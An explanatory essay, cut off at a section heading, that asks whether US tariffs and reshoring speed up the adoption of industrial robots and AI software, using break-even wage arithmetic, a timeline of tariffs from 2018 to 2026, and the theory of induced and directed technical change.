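# How tariffs and reshoring affect the pace of automation and AI adoption

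## The question and the argument in seven premises

A tariff is a tax on imported goods. The United States has raised its tariffs sharply since 2018, and Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal (2026) list eight reasons officials have given for the latest round, including more factory jobs and the return of strategic industries. Faster automation is not one of those reasons, but some economists expect it because a firm that moves its factory from Vietnam to Ohio has to pay Ohio wages, and a robot may cost less than workers at those wages.

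Studies have reached different conclusions about how trade policy affects automation. *Will Trade Uncertainty Boost Automation?* (Firooz, Leduc and colleagues, 2025), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, reports that when trade policy becomes more uncertain, US industries that depend heavily on imported inputs automate more than industries that do not. *Tariffs, Automation, and Business Dynamism* (Auray, Devereux and Eyquem, 2026) uses a model of an open economy and finds that a permanent tariff makes automation less attractive and shifts production towards routine labour. Both could be right, because the first compares industries during periods of uncertainty about future tariffs, while the second follows a whole economy after a permanent tariff. Much of the disagreement about tariffs and robots arises because people use the same words for different questions, so the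 words need to be used carefully.

### Terms

Trade protection means tariffs, quotas and similar measures that make foreign goods or services more expensive or harder to buy. Offshoring is moving production, or the purchase of inputs, abroad, and reshoring is bringing it back. In *Reshoring, Automation, and Labor Markets Under Trade Uncertainty*, Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2024) use "reshoring" to mean a shift from foreign to domestic suppliers, so a US carmaker that replaces a wiring supplier in Mexico with one in Texas has reshored, even without a new factory. They argue that reshoring does not necessarily bring jobs, since firms can automate the work that returns.

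Automation is the use of machines or software for tasks that workers used to do. An industrial robot is a reprogrammable machine arm for production work, and a collaborative robot is one designed to work near people. Economists often measure the spread of such machines by robot density, the number of industrial robots in use per thousand workers. AI software here means AI systems that work on information and have no machine body, such as language models. One reason to distinguish robots from AI software is that customs officers can charge duty on an imported robot but not on a language model that a firm uses over the internet.

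Adoption means using an existing technology, and invention means creating a new one. A firm can respond to a tariff within months by ordering a robot from a catalogue. Inventing a new technology in response takes longer, and the result may be used in countries that have no tariff.

### Three meanings of "raising labour costs"

People who say that protection "raises labour costs" may mean any of three changes, which affect automation differently. Suppose a firm assembles kettles in Vietnam, where labour costs $4 an hour, and the same labour would cost $30 an hour in Ohio. Suppose also that a machine for the job is cheaper than the workers it replaces wherever labour costs more than $20 an hour. This $20 threshold is the break-even wage.

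If a tariff leads the firm to move the work to Ohio, its labour cost rises above the break-even wage and it buys the machine, even though no worker has had a pay rise. The calculation doesn't change for kettle makers already in Ohio, because a machine that pays off at a wage of $20 was already worth buying. Moving work to a higher-wage place therefore adds automation only in the work that moves.

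A rise in wages across the economy affects far more employers. If tariffs increased demand for American workers enough to push pay in Ohio from $30 to $33, every employer there, including warehouses and hospitals that import nothing, would have reason to reconsider machines with a break-even wage between those two figures. Induced innovation, the theory that a rise in the relative price of an input directs invention towards saving it, is mainly about broad changes like this. Evidence that firms automate when wages rise in their own region supports the kettle story only by analogy.

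A tariff on inputs does not change the wage. A duty on steel makes a kettle built in Ohio more expensive whether people or machines assemble it, and the firm may simply make fewer kettles. A duty on the machine is worse for automation because it raises the installed cost, which includes the machine, tooling, programming, safety equipment and fitting the machine into the line. A higher installed cost raises the break-even wage, say from $20 to $23. *Tariffs, Investment, and the Missing Trade Collapse* (Ferrante, Prestipino and colleagues, 2026) also finds that the effect of tariffs depends on which goods a government taxes. In its model, tariffs on consumer goods and intermediate inputs act like supply shocks, while tariffs on capital goods (machines and equipment) act like demand shocks. It finds that the 2025 increases fell mainly on consumer goods and were relatively light on capital goods.

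### An earlier date or a faster rate

"Speeding up automation" is also ambiguous. A tariff might bring adoption forward, so that a firm buys a robot in 2027 that it had planned to buy in 2028. Or it might permanently raise the rate of adoption, so that a larger share of firms automate each year.

If 4% of the firms in an industry that have not yet automated do so each year, about 34% will have automated after ten years. A tariff that brings every purchase forward by one year raises that to about 36%. A tariff that permanently raises the yearly share from 4% to 5% raises it to about 40%, and the gap with the no-tariff case is still widening. After two years, however, the one-year shift has the larger effect, with 11.5% of firms automated, compared with 9.8% under the permanently higher rate and 7.8% without a tariff. Robot orders in the first year or two after a tariff, whether high or unremarkable,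 are therefore weak evidence about whether the tariff has had a lasting effect on the pace of automation.

The same ambiguity affects claims that tariffs slow automation. Auray and colleagues write in one version of their abstract that a permanent tariff "persistently" shifts production towards routine labour, and in another that tariffs "temporarily slow automation". A temporary slowdown would slightly delay the industry's automation, while a persistent shift would put the industry on a different path.

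### The seven premises

The popular form of the argument appears in *Trump Wants Tariffs to Bring Back U.S. Jobs*, a TIME article that quotes the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey (Perrigo, 2025). Frey says that costs are higher in the United States, so firms that produce there have a stronger incentive to automate. It takes seven premises to get from that remark to a worry about safety.

1. Producing at home makes labour dearer to the firm, so a machine pays for itself sooner.
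2. Dearer labour brings more adoption of automation and more invention of it.
3. Shelter from imports does not remove the motive to improve.
4. Protection does bring production home.
5. Uncertainty and dearer machines do not cancel the gain.
6. The added adoption is large beside what would have come anyway, and it includes AI software.
7. Faster adoption puts pressure on safety.

Frey's remark covers premise 1 and the part of premise 2 that concerns adoption. It is close to arithmetic when a suitable machine exists. For many tasks there isn't one, so a firm that reshores must either hire people at $30 an hour or give up the product. It is harder to show that more expensive labour also leads to the invention of the missing machines.

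Premise 3 is included because a tariff weakens a firm's foreign rivals as well as changing where the firm produces. A manager who no longer loses orders to cheaper imports might use the extra profit to buy robots, or might raise prices and keep the old production line running. Economists know most about the opposite case, in which import competition increases, from studying the China shock. This was the surge of Chinese exports from the 1990s to about 2010 and its effects on competing firms and regions. Their findings may or may not apply when a tariff reduces competition.

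Premise 4 is that the work returns to the United States. A tariff on Chinese kettles can instead move the orders to Vietnam or Mexico, or the buyer can pay the duty and keep importing from China. Either way, no one has to pay Ohio wages, so the main mechanism doesn't operate. Much of the argument depends on this premise, which tariff supporters and people who fear automation tend to share without much discussion.

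Premise 5 concerns two ways tariffs can discourage automation even as they create an incentive for it. Tariffs can raise the price of the machines, and a firm that does not know next year's tariff may do well to put off a purchase it cannot reverse. Economists call the benefit of delaying the option value of waiting. They call doubt about future tariffs and trade rules trade policy uncertainty, and often measure it by counting newspaper articles about it. The economist Daron Acemoglu, also quoted by Perrigo, predicted in April 2025 that disruption would at first keep most firms from investing in automation or much else. If the tariffs lasted, he expected firms to bring some supply chains home, but "they will do it via AI and robots."

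The size of the effect (premise 6) gets less attention than its direction. Suppose tariffs brought home production worth 2% of American manufacturing output, and the new plants used twice as many robots per dollar of output as existing ones. The national stock of robots would rise once, by about 4%. If the stock would have grown by 4% a year anyway, the tariffs would put the country one year ahead. Perrigo reports no major increase in automation after the 2018 tariffs, although Frey thinks progress in AI and robotics could make the response stronger this time. AI software needs a separate argument because most of it does work that was never offshored to a factory and doesn't pass through customs.

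Premise 7 differs in kind from the others because tariffs could speed automation without harming safety, as when a firm installs the same robot a year early with the same checks. The premise holds only if the added speed shortens something that protects people, such as the trial period for a robot cell or the tests a firm runs before it gives an AI system access to its records.

### US tariffs from 2018 to December 2026

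Several of the premises depend on how high tariffs are and how long firms expect them to last, and tariff rates have been unusually volatile since 2018.

The first round of tariffs came in 2018 and 2019 under two statutes. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the government respond to unfair foreign trade practices, and Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 covers imports that threaten national security. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Tariff Actions Since 2018* (2026), the government used Section 301 to impose duties of 7.5% to 25% on about $370 billion of imports from China in response to forced technology transfer and related practices. Under Section 232, President Trump imposed tariffs of 25% on most imported steel and 10% on most imported aluminium. The average US tariff on Chinese goods rose from 2.7% in 2017 to about 19% in 2019. Most of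 the duties on China have stayed in place, and in 2024 the government extended most of them and raised some.

The second round began in February 2025. The Congressional Research Service, in *Presidential 2025 Tariff Actions* (2026), identifies two legal bases for it, Section 232 again and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law on national emergencies. Under IEEPA, Trump set duties on China from 4 February and on Canada and Mexico from 4 March. On 2 April he announced "reciprocal" tariffs of at least 10% on nearly every other country, and from 7 August some countries faced rates of up to 41%, according to the law firm Wiley's *Tariff Tracker* (2026). The average rate on Chinese goods reached about 164% in April 2025, fell to about 49% in May and was about 39% in November, according to the Congressional Research Service. Under Section 232, Trump raised the steel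 and aluminium duties to 50% and added duties on cars, copper, lumber and heavy trucks.

On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held that IEEPA does not authorise the president to impose tariffs. Hickey's *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs* (2026) reports this holding and a vote of six to three, and the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) reports the same holding. The Court based its decision on what the statute permits and left the Section 232 and Section 301 duties in place.

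The same day, Trump announced a replacement tariff of 10% on all countries under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. That section limits tariffs to 15% and 150 days, as Kelley Drye's *Court of International Trade Holds Section 122 Tariffs Unlawful* (2026) explains. The tariff took effect on 24 February. On 7 May the Court of International Trade ruled it unlawful by two votes to one, but its order protected only three importers, and an appeals court then suspended the ruling. All other importers kept paying, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Section 122 tariff remains in place following appeals court ruling* (2026). The tariff expired on 24 July.

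New duties took effect that day. The Office of the United States Trade Representative, USTR (2026), had announced them on 23 July under Section 301. They apply to 60 economies that, in USTR's view, fail to ban imports made with forced labour or to enforce such a ban. The rate is 10% or 12.5%. For the European Union, Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and Switzerland, that rate includes the ordinary duty. Goods already subject to Section 232 duties are exempt, as are goods that meet the rules of the trade agreement with Canada and Mexico.

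Further US tariffs are pending. On 25 November 2026, USTR (2026) found under Section 301 that 14 economies contribute to "structural excess capacity", which Almazora (2026), in *New Section 301 tariffs target China, EU and 12 other trade partners*, explains as factory output that exceeds real demand. *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists draft ceilings of 35% for Vietnam, 25% for India, 20% for China and Singapore, and 15% or 18% for the rest. China would still face the highest tariffs on many goods, because its new duty would be added to the Section 301 tariffs of 2018. Comments close on 5 January 2027 and hearings open on 25 January, so none of these duties is in force. A Section 232 investigation of robots and industrial machinery ended in October 2026 with an order to negotiate and no immediate tariff.

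The kettle maker in Vietnam faced a general US duty on its goods of 10% in the spring of 2025, 20% from that August, 10% from late February 2026 and 12.5% from late July. The November draft would raise the duty to as much as 35%, or to 20% if Vietnam concludes a trade agreement with the United States. An assembly line in Ohio would take years to earn back its cost, and the owner cannot say which of these rates will apply during that time.

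## When a machine becomes cheaper than a worker

According to premise 1, producing at home makes labour more expensive for the firm, so a machine pays for itself sooner. The machine is cheaper than a worker once the wage rises above the break-even wage, which we assumed to be $20 in the kettle example. To calculate the break-even wage for a real machine, a firm needs to know the machine's annual cost, the hours of work it saves per unit and the number of units it will make.

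### The break-even rule

A machine costs its owner money every year in three ways. The owner pays interest on the money spent, or gives up what that money could have earned elsewhere. The machine loses value as it wears out or goes out of date. It also needs maintenance. Interest and depreciation are both proportional to the installed cost, so

yearly machine cost = installed cost × (interest rate + depreciation rate) + maintenance.

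Dividing this by the number of units made in a year gives the machine cost per unit. Against it stands the labour that the machine saves. The firm gains from using the machine when

wage × hours saved per unit > machine cost per unit.

"Wage" here means the full hourly cost of a worker, including benefits and payroll taxes. The break-even wage is the machine's yearly cost divided by the hours of work it saves in a year.

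*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) applies the same rule to AI software. In its model, a task takes either one hour of human labour or some computing plus *v* hours of human labour to review and correct the result. Firms use the AI when the wages saved, (1 − *v*) times the hourly wage, exceed the cost of the computing. If a firm must first pay to fit the AI into its work, the later savings, discounted for delay, must also cover that investment. For a physical machine, the yearly charge for interest and depreciation accounts for the upfront investment by spreading the installed cost over the years of use.

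The tariff rate does not appear in the rule. Suppose the firm sells each unit at the same price and buys the same materials whichever technique it uses. Its profit per unit by hand is the price minus materials and labour. Its profit per unit by machine is the price minus materials, a smaller amount of labour and the machine cost. The price and the materials cancel out when the two profits are compared. A tariff on competing imports may let the firm charge more, and a duty on steel may raise its materials bill, but each changes both profits by the same amount.

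A tariff can therefore change a firm's choice between machines and workers only if it changes one of the quantities in the rule. It can move production to a place with different wages, change how many units the firm sells, or change wages where the firm already produces. It can also change the price of the machine, as a duty on imported robots does.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A firm makes a product that uses $20 of materials per unit. Each unit takes one hour of labour by hand, or 0.2 hours with a machine. Labour costs $40 an hour at home and $8 abroad. The machine costs $600,000 installed. Interest and depreciation come to 20% of that, or $120,000 a year, and maintenance adds $30,000. The machine therefore costs $150,000 a year, or $15 a unit if the firm makes 10,000 units a year.

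| Where and how | Materials | Labour | Machine | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abroad, by hand | $20 | $8.00 | – | $28.00 |
| Abroad, by machine | $20 | $1.60 | $15 | $36.60 |
| At home, by hand | $20 | $40.00 | – | $60.00 |
| At home, by machine | $20 | $8.00 | $15 | $43.00 |

The machine saves 8,000 hours of work a year, so its break-even wage is $150,000 ÷ 8,000, or $18.75 an hour. The firm works by hand abroad because wages there are below that, but it would use the machine at home, where they are higher. After maintenance, the machine would save $290,000 a year at home and earn back its price in about two years. Abroad, it would save $34,000 a year and take almost 18 years to pay for itself.

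Without a tariff, the firm produces abroad for $28. Producing at home becomes cheaper when $28 plus the tariff exceeds the home cost. Without the machine, the home cost would be $60 and the tariff would have to be 114% (60 ÷ 28 − 1). With the machine, the home cost is $43 and a 54% tariff is enough. At any tariff between 54% and 114%, the work comes home only because the machine exists. The work also comes back automated, so making 10,000 units takes one person at home instead of the five or so who made them by hand abroad.

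Volume can reverse this result. At 3,000 units a year the machine costs $50 a unit, which brings the home cost to $78 by machine, against $60 by hand. The work then returns only if the tariff reaches 114%, and people do it by hand. With a home wage of $40, the machine is cheaper than hand work only above about 4,700 units a year. A tariff could therefore also affect automation at a firm that never moved abroad. If the firm makes 4,000 units a year by hand and a tariff on its foreign rivals raises its sales to 5,000, it gains a reason to buy the machine. It would lose that reason if more expensive materials or foreign retaliation cut its sales from 5,000 to 4,000.

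The firm may also have a cheaper option than the full machine. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) models firms that choose between full, partial and no automation. In the model, a high fixed cost can rule out adoption altogether. Suppose a simpler machine costs $50,000 a year and cuts the work on each unit from one hour to 0.6. At home, it pays for itself if the firm makes at least 3,125 units a year. A firm that makes 4,000 units a year would buy the simpler machine and keep most of its workers.

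### When the tariff is high enough

The 54% threshold is well above the general duties the kettle maker in Vietnam has faced, and even above the 35% ceiling in the November draft. The average duty on Chinese goods passed both thresholds only briefly, in April 2025. A shipping cost of $3 a unit would lower the thresholds a little, to 43% with the machine and 104% without it.

Materials matter much more, because customs officers charge duty on the whole value of the product, while the home producer's disadvantage lies only in labour and machines. Suppose each unit contains $60 of materials instead of $20. The product then costs $68 abroad, $83 at home by machine and $100 at home by hand, so the thresholds are 22% with the machine and 47% without it. A 35% tariff would bring this production home only with the machine. The mechanism behind premise 1 can therefore work at tariffs that governments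 charge, mainly for products in which labour is a small part of the value. A duty on the materials works against it. A 15% duty on that $60 adds $9 to the home cost and raises the lower threshold from 22% to 35%, although the machine is still $17 cheaper than hand work.

A tariff that brings production back increases automation only if the machine's break-even wage lies between the two countries' wages. Neither factory would use a machine with a break-even wage of $50. If the machine in the original example ran nearly around the clock and made 25,000 units for the same $150,000 a year, its break-even wage would be $7.50. The foreign factory, which pays $8 an hour, would already use it, and a tariff would only move an automated line from one country to the other. Cheaper machines lower the tariff needed to bring production back, but once they are cheap enough for the foreign factory to use,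 the tariff adds no automation.

### How much sooner a firm adopts

Now take a firm that is already at home and for which the machine does not quite pay. Its wage is $40 and the break-even wage is $50. Suppose the cost of machine work falls by 5% a year relative to wages, because machines get cheaper or better or because pay rises. Since the fall compounds, the wait is a logarithm:

years until adoption = ln(break-even wage ÷ wage) ÷ yearly rate of fall.

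Here that is ln(1.25) ÷ 0.05, or about 4.5 years. If a tariff permanently raises the wage by 10%, to $44, the wait becomes ln(50 ÷ 44) ÷ 0.05, or about 2.6 years. The difference is 1.9 years, and it would be the same for any other starting gap that takes longer than that to close, because the break-even wage cancels out:

years gained = ln(1 + wage rise) ÷ yearly rate of fall.

| Lasting wage rise | Cost falls 2% a year | 5% a year | 10% a year | 20% a year |
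|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4 years | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 4.8 years | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 9.1 years | 3.6 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

The faster a technology improves, the less a wage rise changes the date when it becomes cheaper than a worker, so the effect is likely to be smallest for AI software. For a slowly improving machine, a modest wage rise can bring that date forward by several years. In every cell of the table, the wage rise brings the date forward but does not change how fast the technology spreads afterwards. The technology would spread faster only if wages kept growing faster than before or the tariff made the machines improve faster.

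Relocation has a much larger effect on the work that moves. In the worked example, the foreign factory pays $8 an hour and would not buy the machine for another 17 years (ln(18.75 ÷ 8) ÷ 0.05). Even if its wages grew fast enough that machine costs fell 8% a year relative to wages, it would still wait more than ten years. If the work moves home, the new factory buys the machine the day it opens. A tariff that moves a small amount of production could therefore matter as much as one that slightly raises pay everywhere, though it affects far fewer firms.

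The formula also assumes that a machine exists and that firms are waiting for it to become affordable. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) instead assumes that capital is already cheaper than labour for every task machines can do, so people do only the tasks that machines can't. In that model, firms automate more only when machines become able to do new tasks, and a small rise in wages would not increase adoption. Factories probably contain both kinds of task, and the formula applies only to those where price is the obstacle.

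### How realistic the numbers are

The home wage of $40 is close to the American average for this kind of work. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026), production workers in manufacturing cost their employers $38.86 an hour in March 2026, of which $25.36 was pay and the rest benefits. (The average for everyone in manufacturing, including managers and engineers, was $48.27.) But a quarter of the country's 9 million production workers earned under $18 an hour in 2024, according to Helper's *Written Testimony* (2026) to a House subcommittee. With benefits in the usual proportion, such a worker costs less than about $28 an hour. At $28, the machine in the example has to make about 6,700 units to pay for itself, compared with 4,700 at $40.

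The foreign wage is harder to estimate because it varies widely between countries. Using the kettle maker's $4 wage instead of $8 lowers the foreign cost to $24 and raises the tariff thresholds to 79% with the machine and 150% without it. A given tariff is least likely to bring work home from the countries with the cheapest labour.

North American companies ordered 36,766 robots for $2.25 billion in 2025, or about $61,000 each, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Robot Orders Grow 6.6% in 2025* (2026). A paper on robot programming in the symposium volume *Artificial Intelligence* (2020) puts the robot at a quarter of the total investment, which would bring the average project to $245,000. *Enabling Digitalization in Modular Robotic Systems Integration* (2024) reports that fitting a robot into a production line sometimes costs four to five times as much as the hardware, which would bring the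 total to between $300,000 and $370,000. *Industrial Robot Integration*, a vendor's guide and so a weaker source, lists installed cells at $60,000 to $350,000. The $600,000 in the example is too much for one average robot but about right for a line with two.

A $245,000 robot, with yearly costs at the same 25% of installed cost as in the example, has to save the firm about $61,000 a year. If labor costs $38.86 an hour, the robot must save nearly 1,600 hours of work a year, or four-fifths of a full-time job. At $8 an hour, it must save about 7,700 hours, or almost four jobs. One robot on one shift can plausibly replace four-fifths of a job but rarely almost four jobs, which is good evidence for premise 1 where a suitable robot is on sale.

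Integration costs alone can determine whether a robot is cheaper than a foreign worker. *Models Matter* (2026) estimates the cost of a laboratory robot arm at about $40,000, including mounting and safety documents but no custom cell. In 24 hours, the arm does about 75% of what a person does in an eight-hour shift. The paper estimates its lifetime electricity bill at $800, which implies a life of about 20,000 hours at the stated power use and price. That is enough to replace about 5,000 hours of human work, so the arm costs about $8 for each human hour it replaces, before interest, upkeep and supervision. In an ordinary factory, where the $30,000 robot would be only a quarter of the investment, the figure would be about $24. A factory abroad that pays workers $8 an hour might just consider the arm at $8 but would certainly refuse it at $24, while an American factory that pays $38.86 could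 afford either.

The yearly charge of 20% depends on how long the machine lasts. It could consist of 8% interest and 12% depreciation for a machine that lasts about eight years. The International Federation of Robotics assumes in its statistics that robots last 12 years, and Müller (2025), in *World Robotics 2025*, cites a study from 2000 that suggested nearly 15. He also notes that companies write robots off over five years under American tax law, and that cheap robots may last less than that. A 12-year life would lower the break-even wage in the example from $18.75 to $16, and a five-year life would raise it to $24.75. Both figures are still between the two wages, but the tariff that brings the work home would be 46% with a 12-year life and 71% with a five-year life.

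The least certain input is the 5% yearly fall in machine costs relative to wages. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Compensation costs for private industry workers up 3.3 percent* (2026) covers the year to June 2026. With pay rising at that rate, the cost of a unit of machine work would have to fall by 1.7% a year to make up the rest. Robot prices have risen instead. North American buyers paid about $51,000 per robot in the first nine months of 2021, according to Vision Systems Design's *Q3 Robot Orders Put 2021 on Track for Biggest Year Yet* (2021). The 2025 average was 20% higher. In the second quarter of 2026 the average was nearly $70,000, up 16% in a year, based on figures in The Robot Report's *Q2 2026 robotics demand increased across industries, reports A3* (2026). If the full cost of machine work were rising like that, machines would be getting more expensive relative to workers, and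 a firm that can't yet justify buying them would not be able to later.

Average prices can mislead, though, because customers do not buy the same mix of robots every year. The Japan Robot Association's quarterly statistics, *マニピュレータ、ロボット統計* (2026), show that the average value of a robot shipped by Japanese manufacturers rose by 16% between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, to ¥5.3 million. Yet the average fell by 2% for welding robots and did not change for robots that load machine tools and do machining work. The averages also leave out integration, which accounts for most of the spending, and any improvement in what a robot can do.

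Integration costs can fall quickly, at least for a firm that repeats the same job. Helper quotes the head of Formic, a company that deploys robots in factories, who says it has cut deployment costs by about 60%, mostly through experience at more than 100 sites, though this is one company's account of its own robots. The same cut to the installed cost in the example would lower the break-even wage to $9.75 and the tariff threshold to 28%, and the machine would be profitable at home even at 3,000 units a year. No plausible wage rise from a tariff would have as large an effect. In the foreign factory, the machine would then be only $1.75 an hour short of breaking even.

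The evidence is mixed, so 5% is a guess. Any rate between 2% and 10% is defensible, and across that range the effect of a 10% wage rise varies from one year to five.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats the remaining 0.2 hours of work as the same kind of labour as the hour it replaces. But a machine may need technicians instead of assemblers, and installation, maintenance and repair workers in manufacturing cost $51.26 an hour in March 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. At that rate, the home cost by machine rises from $43 to about $45, and the tariff threshold rises from 54% to 62%. A small firm may not find such workers at a wage it can afford. Helper describes manufacturers that lack the technical staff to choose a robot or redesign the work around it, and says one bad hire or failed installation could put them out of business.

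The installed cost is also uncertain until the line works. In interviews for *The State of Industrial Robotics* (2020), companies described long periods of adjustment after installation, and some said there were too few integrators to meet demand. *Enabling Digitalization in Modular Robotic Systems Integration* gives an example of a robot system whose design needed changes because the site had changed and a pole now stood in the robot's path. In the worked example, every six months the machine stands idle costs the firm $75,000. If a tariff brought many factories home at once, they would compete for the same integrators, which would probably lengthen delays and raise prices.

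Better software could ease this. Müller notes that many suppliers now offer robots that a worker can program by guiding the arm by hand, so simple jobs may need no integrator. More advanced AI control has its own costs. The survey *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026) reports that high system cost is still a barrier to adoption and that the industry lacks common standards for integration. It also notes that a top-end graphics processor can use more than twice as much power as a typical collaborative robot.

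The interest rate in the rule applies only if someone will lend the firm the money. If a small firm has to pay 15% instead of 8%, the break-even wage in the example rises from $18.75 to $24. Helper finds that American firms have particular trouble borrowing between $1 million and $5 million, and that lenders' caution is often reasonable because the firm cannot be sure of its orders. A supplier that buys the machine to make 10,000 units gains $170,000 a year compared with hand work, but loses $54,000 a year if its customer then orders only 3,000. A supplier with thin margins may decline to take that risk even when the full order is likely.

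Finally, the rule assumes that the product stays the same for as long as the machine lasts. When the product changes, a company can reuse the robot but not much of the tooling and programming around it. *The State of Industrial Robotics* reports that even small changes to a production line bring "re-integration" costs. Suppose the robots in the example account for $150,000 of the $600,000 and last 12 years, while the other $450,000 is worthless once the product changes. If the product lasts three years, the machine costs about $24 a unit, the break-even wage is $30, and reshoring the work requires a tariff of 86%. If the product lasts two years, the break-even wage is $39.44. At a home wage of $40, the machine then saves only 45 cents a unit, so a careful manager would probably hire people instead.

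## Whether dearer labour brings more automation

The break-even rule covers one firm and one machine that is already on sale. Premise 2 is the wider claim that dearer labour leads many firms to adopt machines and inventors to design new ones. The claim about invention goes back to the British economist John Hicks, who wrote in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that a change in the relative prices of inputs is "itself a spur to invention", particularly invention that saves the input that has become expensive. Later economists built the theory of induced innovation on that remark, though some of them doubted it.

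### Hicks, Habakkuk and Salter

The best-known historical case for Hicks's claim is H. J. Habakkuk's 1962 comparison of American and British industry in the nineteenth century. Habakkuk argued that American manufacturers mechanised faster because their labour was scarcer and more expensive. Acemoglu (2010), in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, cites two similar arguments. Robert Allen attributes the Industrial Revolution partly to high British wages. The spinning jenny, the water frame and the carding machine spread quickly in Britain but slowly in France and India, where they saved less money because wages were lower. Mark Elvin suggests that Chinese producers in the fourteenth century had a sophisticated spinning wheel for hemp, but later abandoned it and never used it for cotton because labour was so cheap.

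These cases are suggestive, but Britain and India differed in much more than wages. The cases are also better evidence about adoption than about invention. A French mill owner who did not use the jenny was making the same calculation as in the worked example of the foreign factory.

The economist W. E. G. Salter objected in 1960 that a firm wants to reduce its total cost, so a dollar saved on steel is worth as much to it as a dollar saved on wages. On this view, high wages give a firm more reason to cut costs but no special reason to look for ways to save labour.

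Firms want the largest saving, as Salter assumed, but wages can still affect which costs they try to cut. The product in the worked example takes $40 of labour and $20 of materials when workers make it by hand in the home country. Suppose an engineer can spend a year cutting either the labour or the materials by 10%. Cutting labour saves $4 a unit and cutting materials saves $2, so the engineer works on labour. In the foreign factory, the same two projects save 80 cents and $2, so the engineer there works on materials.

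The result also depends on how hard each kind of saving is to find. If the labour project took three years instead of one, the engineer at home would do better to work on materials. *Optimal "Induced" Technical Change* (Kamien and Schwartz, 1968) generalises this to a firm with a fixed research budget. The best direction for the firm's research depends on its present technology, relative input prices and the relative cost of each kind of advance. For example, high wages won't produce a machine for sewing soft fabric if that machine is far harder to invent than a way to waste less cloth.

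### Which inputs inventors work for

Economists in the 1960s tried to turn Hicks's remark into a model of the whole economy. Acemoglu (2014), in *Localized and Biased Technologies*, describes the typical version, in which each firm chooses between making labour more productive and making another input, such as capital, more productive. More progress on one means less on the other. The firm chooses the mix that cuts its costs fastest, and the value of each improvement depends on that input's share of the total:

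rate of cost reduction = labour's share × growth in labour's productivity + the other input's share × growth in its productivity.

This is the same choice the engineer faced, since labour makes up two-thirds of the cost at home and less than a third abroad. But the model's firms try to cut costs as fast as they can now, when they should care about their profits over time. If they did maximise profit, the model would break down. Doubling all the inputs doubles output, and doubling the productivity of each input doubles it again, so a firm that chose both its inputs and their productivity would always gain by growing, and the economy could not consist of many small competitors.

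Acemoglu and others solved this problem in the late 1990s by separating the inventors of machines from their users. In their theory of directed technical change, some companies invent machines and sell them at a monopoly price, while the firms that buy them take the available technology as given. This also describes robots better, because a kettle maker adopts robots but rarely invents one.

*Directed technical change* (Acemoglu, 2002) describes two forces that determine which inputs inventors try to make more productive. The price effect favours the scarce input, because goods that need scarce labour sell at high prices and a tool that makes that labour more productive is worth a lot to its buyer. The market-size effect favours the abundant input, because a tool sells more copies where more workers can use it. Which force is stronger depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of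 how easily producers can replace one input with the other. When replacement is easy, the market-size effect is stronger and inventors concentrate on the abundant input.

Scarce labour always tilts technology against labour in this framework, whichever of the two effects is stronger. This does not necessarily support Hicks, because the tilt can come about in two ways. Inventors may produce fewer tools that help workers, or they may produce more machines that replace workers, and only the extra machines would speed up automation.

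### The condition in symbols

Acemoglu's 2010 paper supplies the condition that separates the two. Write output as G(L, Z, θ), where L is the amount of labour, Z stands for all other inputs and θ is the level of technology. Developing technology of level θ costs C(θ). In the main version of the model, a monopolist chooses the θ that makes G(L, Z, θ) − C(θ) as large as possible, so it improves the technology until one more step adds as much to G as it costs:

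∂G/∂θ = C′(θ).

Now let the amount of labour change slightly. If θ is a single number, differentiating this equation gives

dθ/dL = (∂²G/∂L∂θ) ÷ (C″(θ) − ∂²G/∂θ²).

The denominator is positive, because each further step in technology costs more than the last and brings no greater benefit. The sign therefore depends on ∂²G/∂L∂θ, the effect of better technology on labour's marginal product, which is the output that one more worker adds. If better technology lowers labour's marginal product, this term is negative and scarcer labour leads to more technology, which Acemoglu calls strongly labour saving. If better technology raises labour's marginal product, scarcer labour leads to less technology, which he calls strongly labour complementary.

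A tomato harvester and a fertiliser illustrate the two cases in San (2021), *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*. The harvester does work that pickers would otherwise do, while the fertiliser lets the same number of workers produce a larger crop. As an invented example, suppose that a farm's output in crates is 100 times the square root of its number of pickers, that the harvester does the work of 44 pickers, and that the fertiliser raises output by 20%.

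| | 100 pickers | 64 pickers |
|---|---|---|
| Crates with neither | 1,000 | 800 |
| Crates with the harvester | 1,200 | 1,039 |
| Crates with the fertiliser | 1,200 | 960 |
| Gain from the harvester | 200 | 239 |
| Gain from the fertiliser | 200 | 160 |

With 100 pickers, the harvester and the fertiliser are worth the same. When 36 pickers leave, the harvester becomes more valuable and the fertiliser less so, so someone deciding which to develop would choose the harvester.

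Most standard models of economic growth treat technology like the fertiliser, so they predict that scarce labour slows progress. Models in which machines take over workers' tasks tend to predict the reverse. The theory therefore supports premise 2 for industrial robots, which take over tasks, but not the broader idea that dearer labour speeds up technology in general. Wages have risen along with technology for two centuries, and Acemoglu notes that this makes it more plausible that technology as a whole raises labour's marginal product. A country with dearer labour might get more robots and fewer of the tools that make workers better at their jobs.

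The condition concerns scarce labour, but a firm that reshores faces expensive labour. Acemoglu shows that the two are equivalent in a competitive labour market if employers still hire fewer people at higher wages once technology has adjusted. A minimum wage above the market wage then encourages labour-saving technology just as a shortage of workers would.

More automation is not necessarily a gain, however. A small rise in wages may lead firms to buy machines that were already available, but those purchases can't make the economy richer, because firms would already have bought any machines that raised net output at the old wage. Higher wages can raise output by prompting new inventions, because inventors with a monopoly develop less technology than would be best for the economy. Even then, the country may lose more from having fewer people at work than it gains from the inventions.

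### When the braceros left

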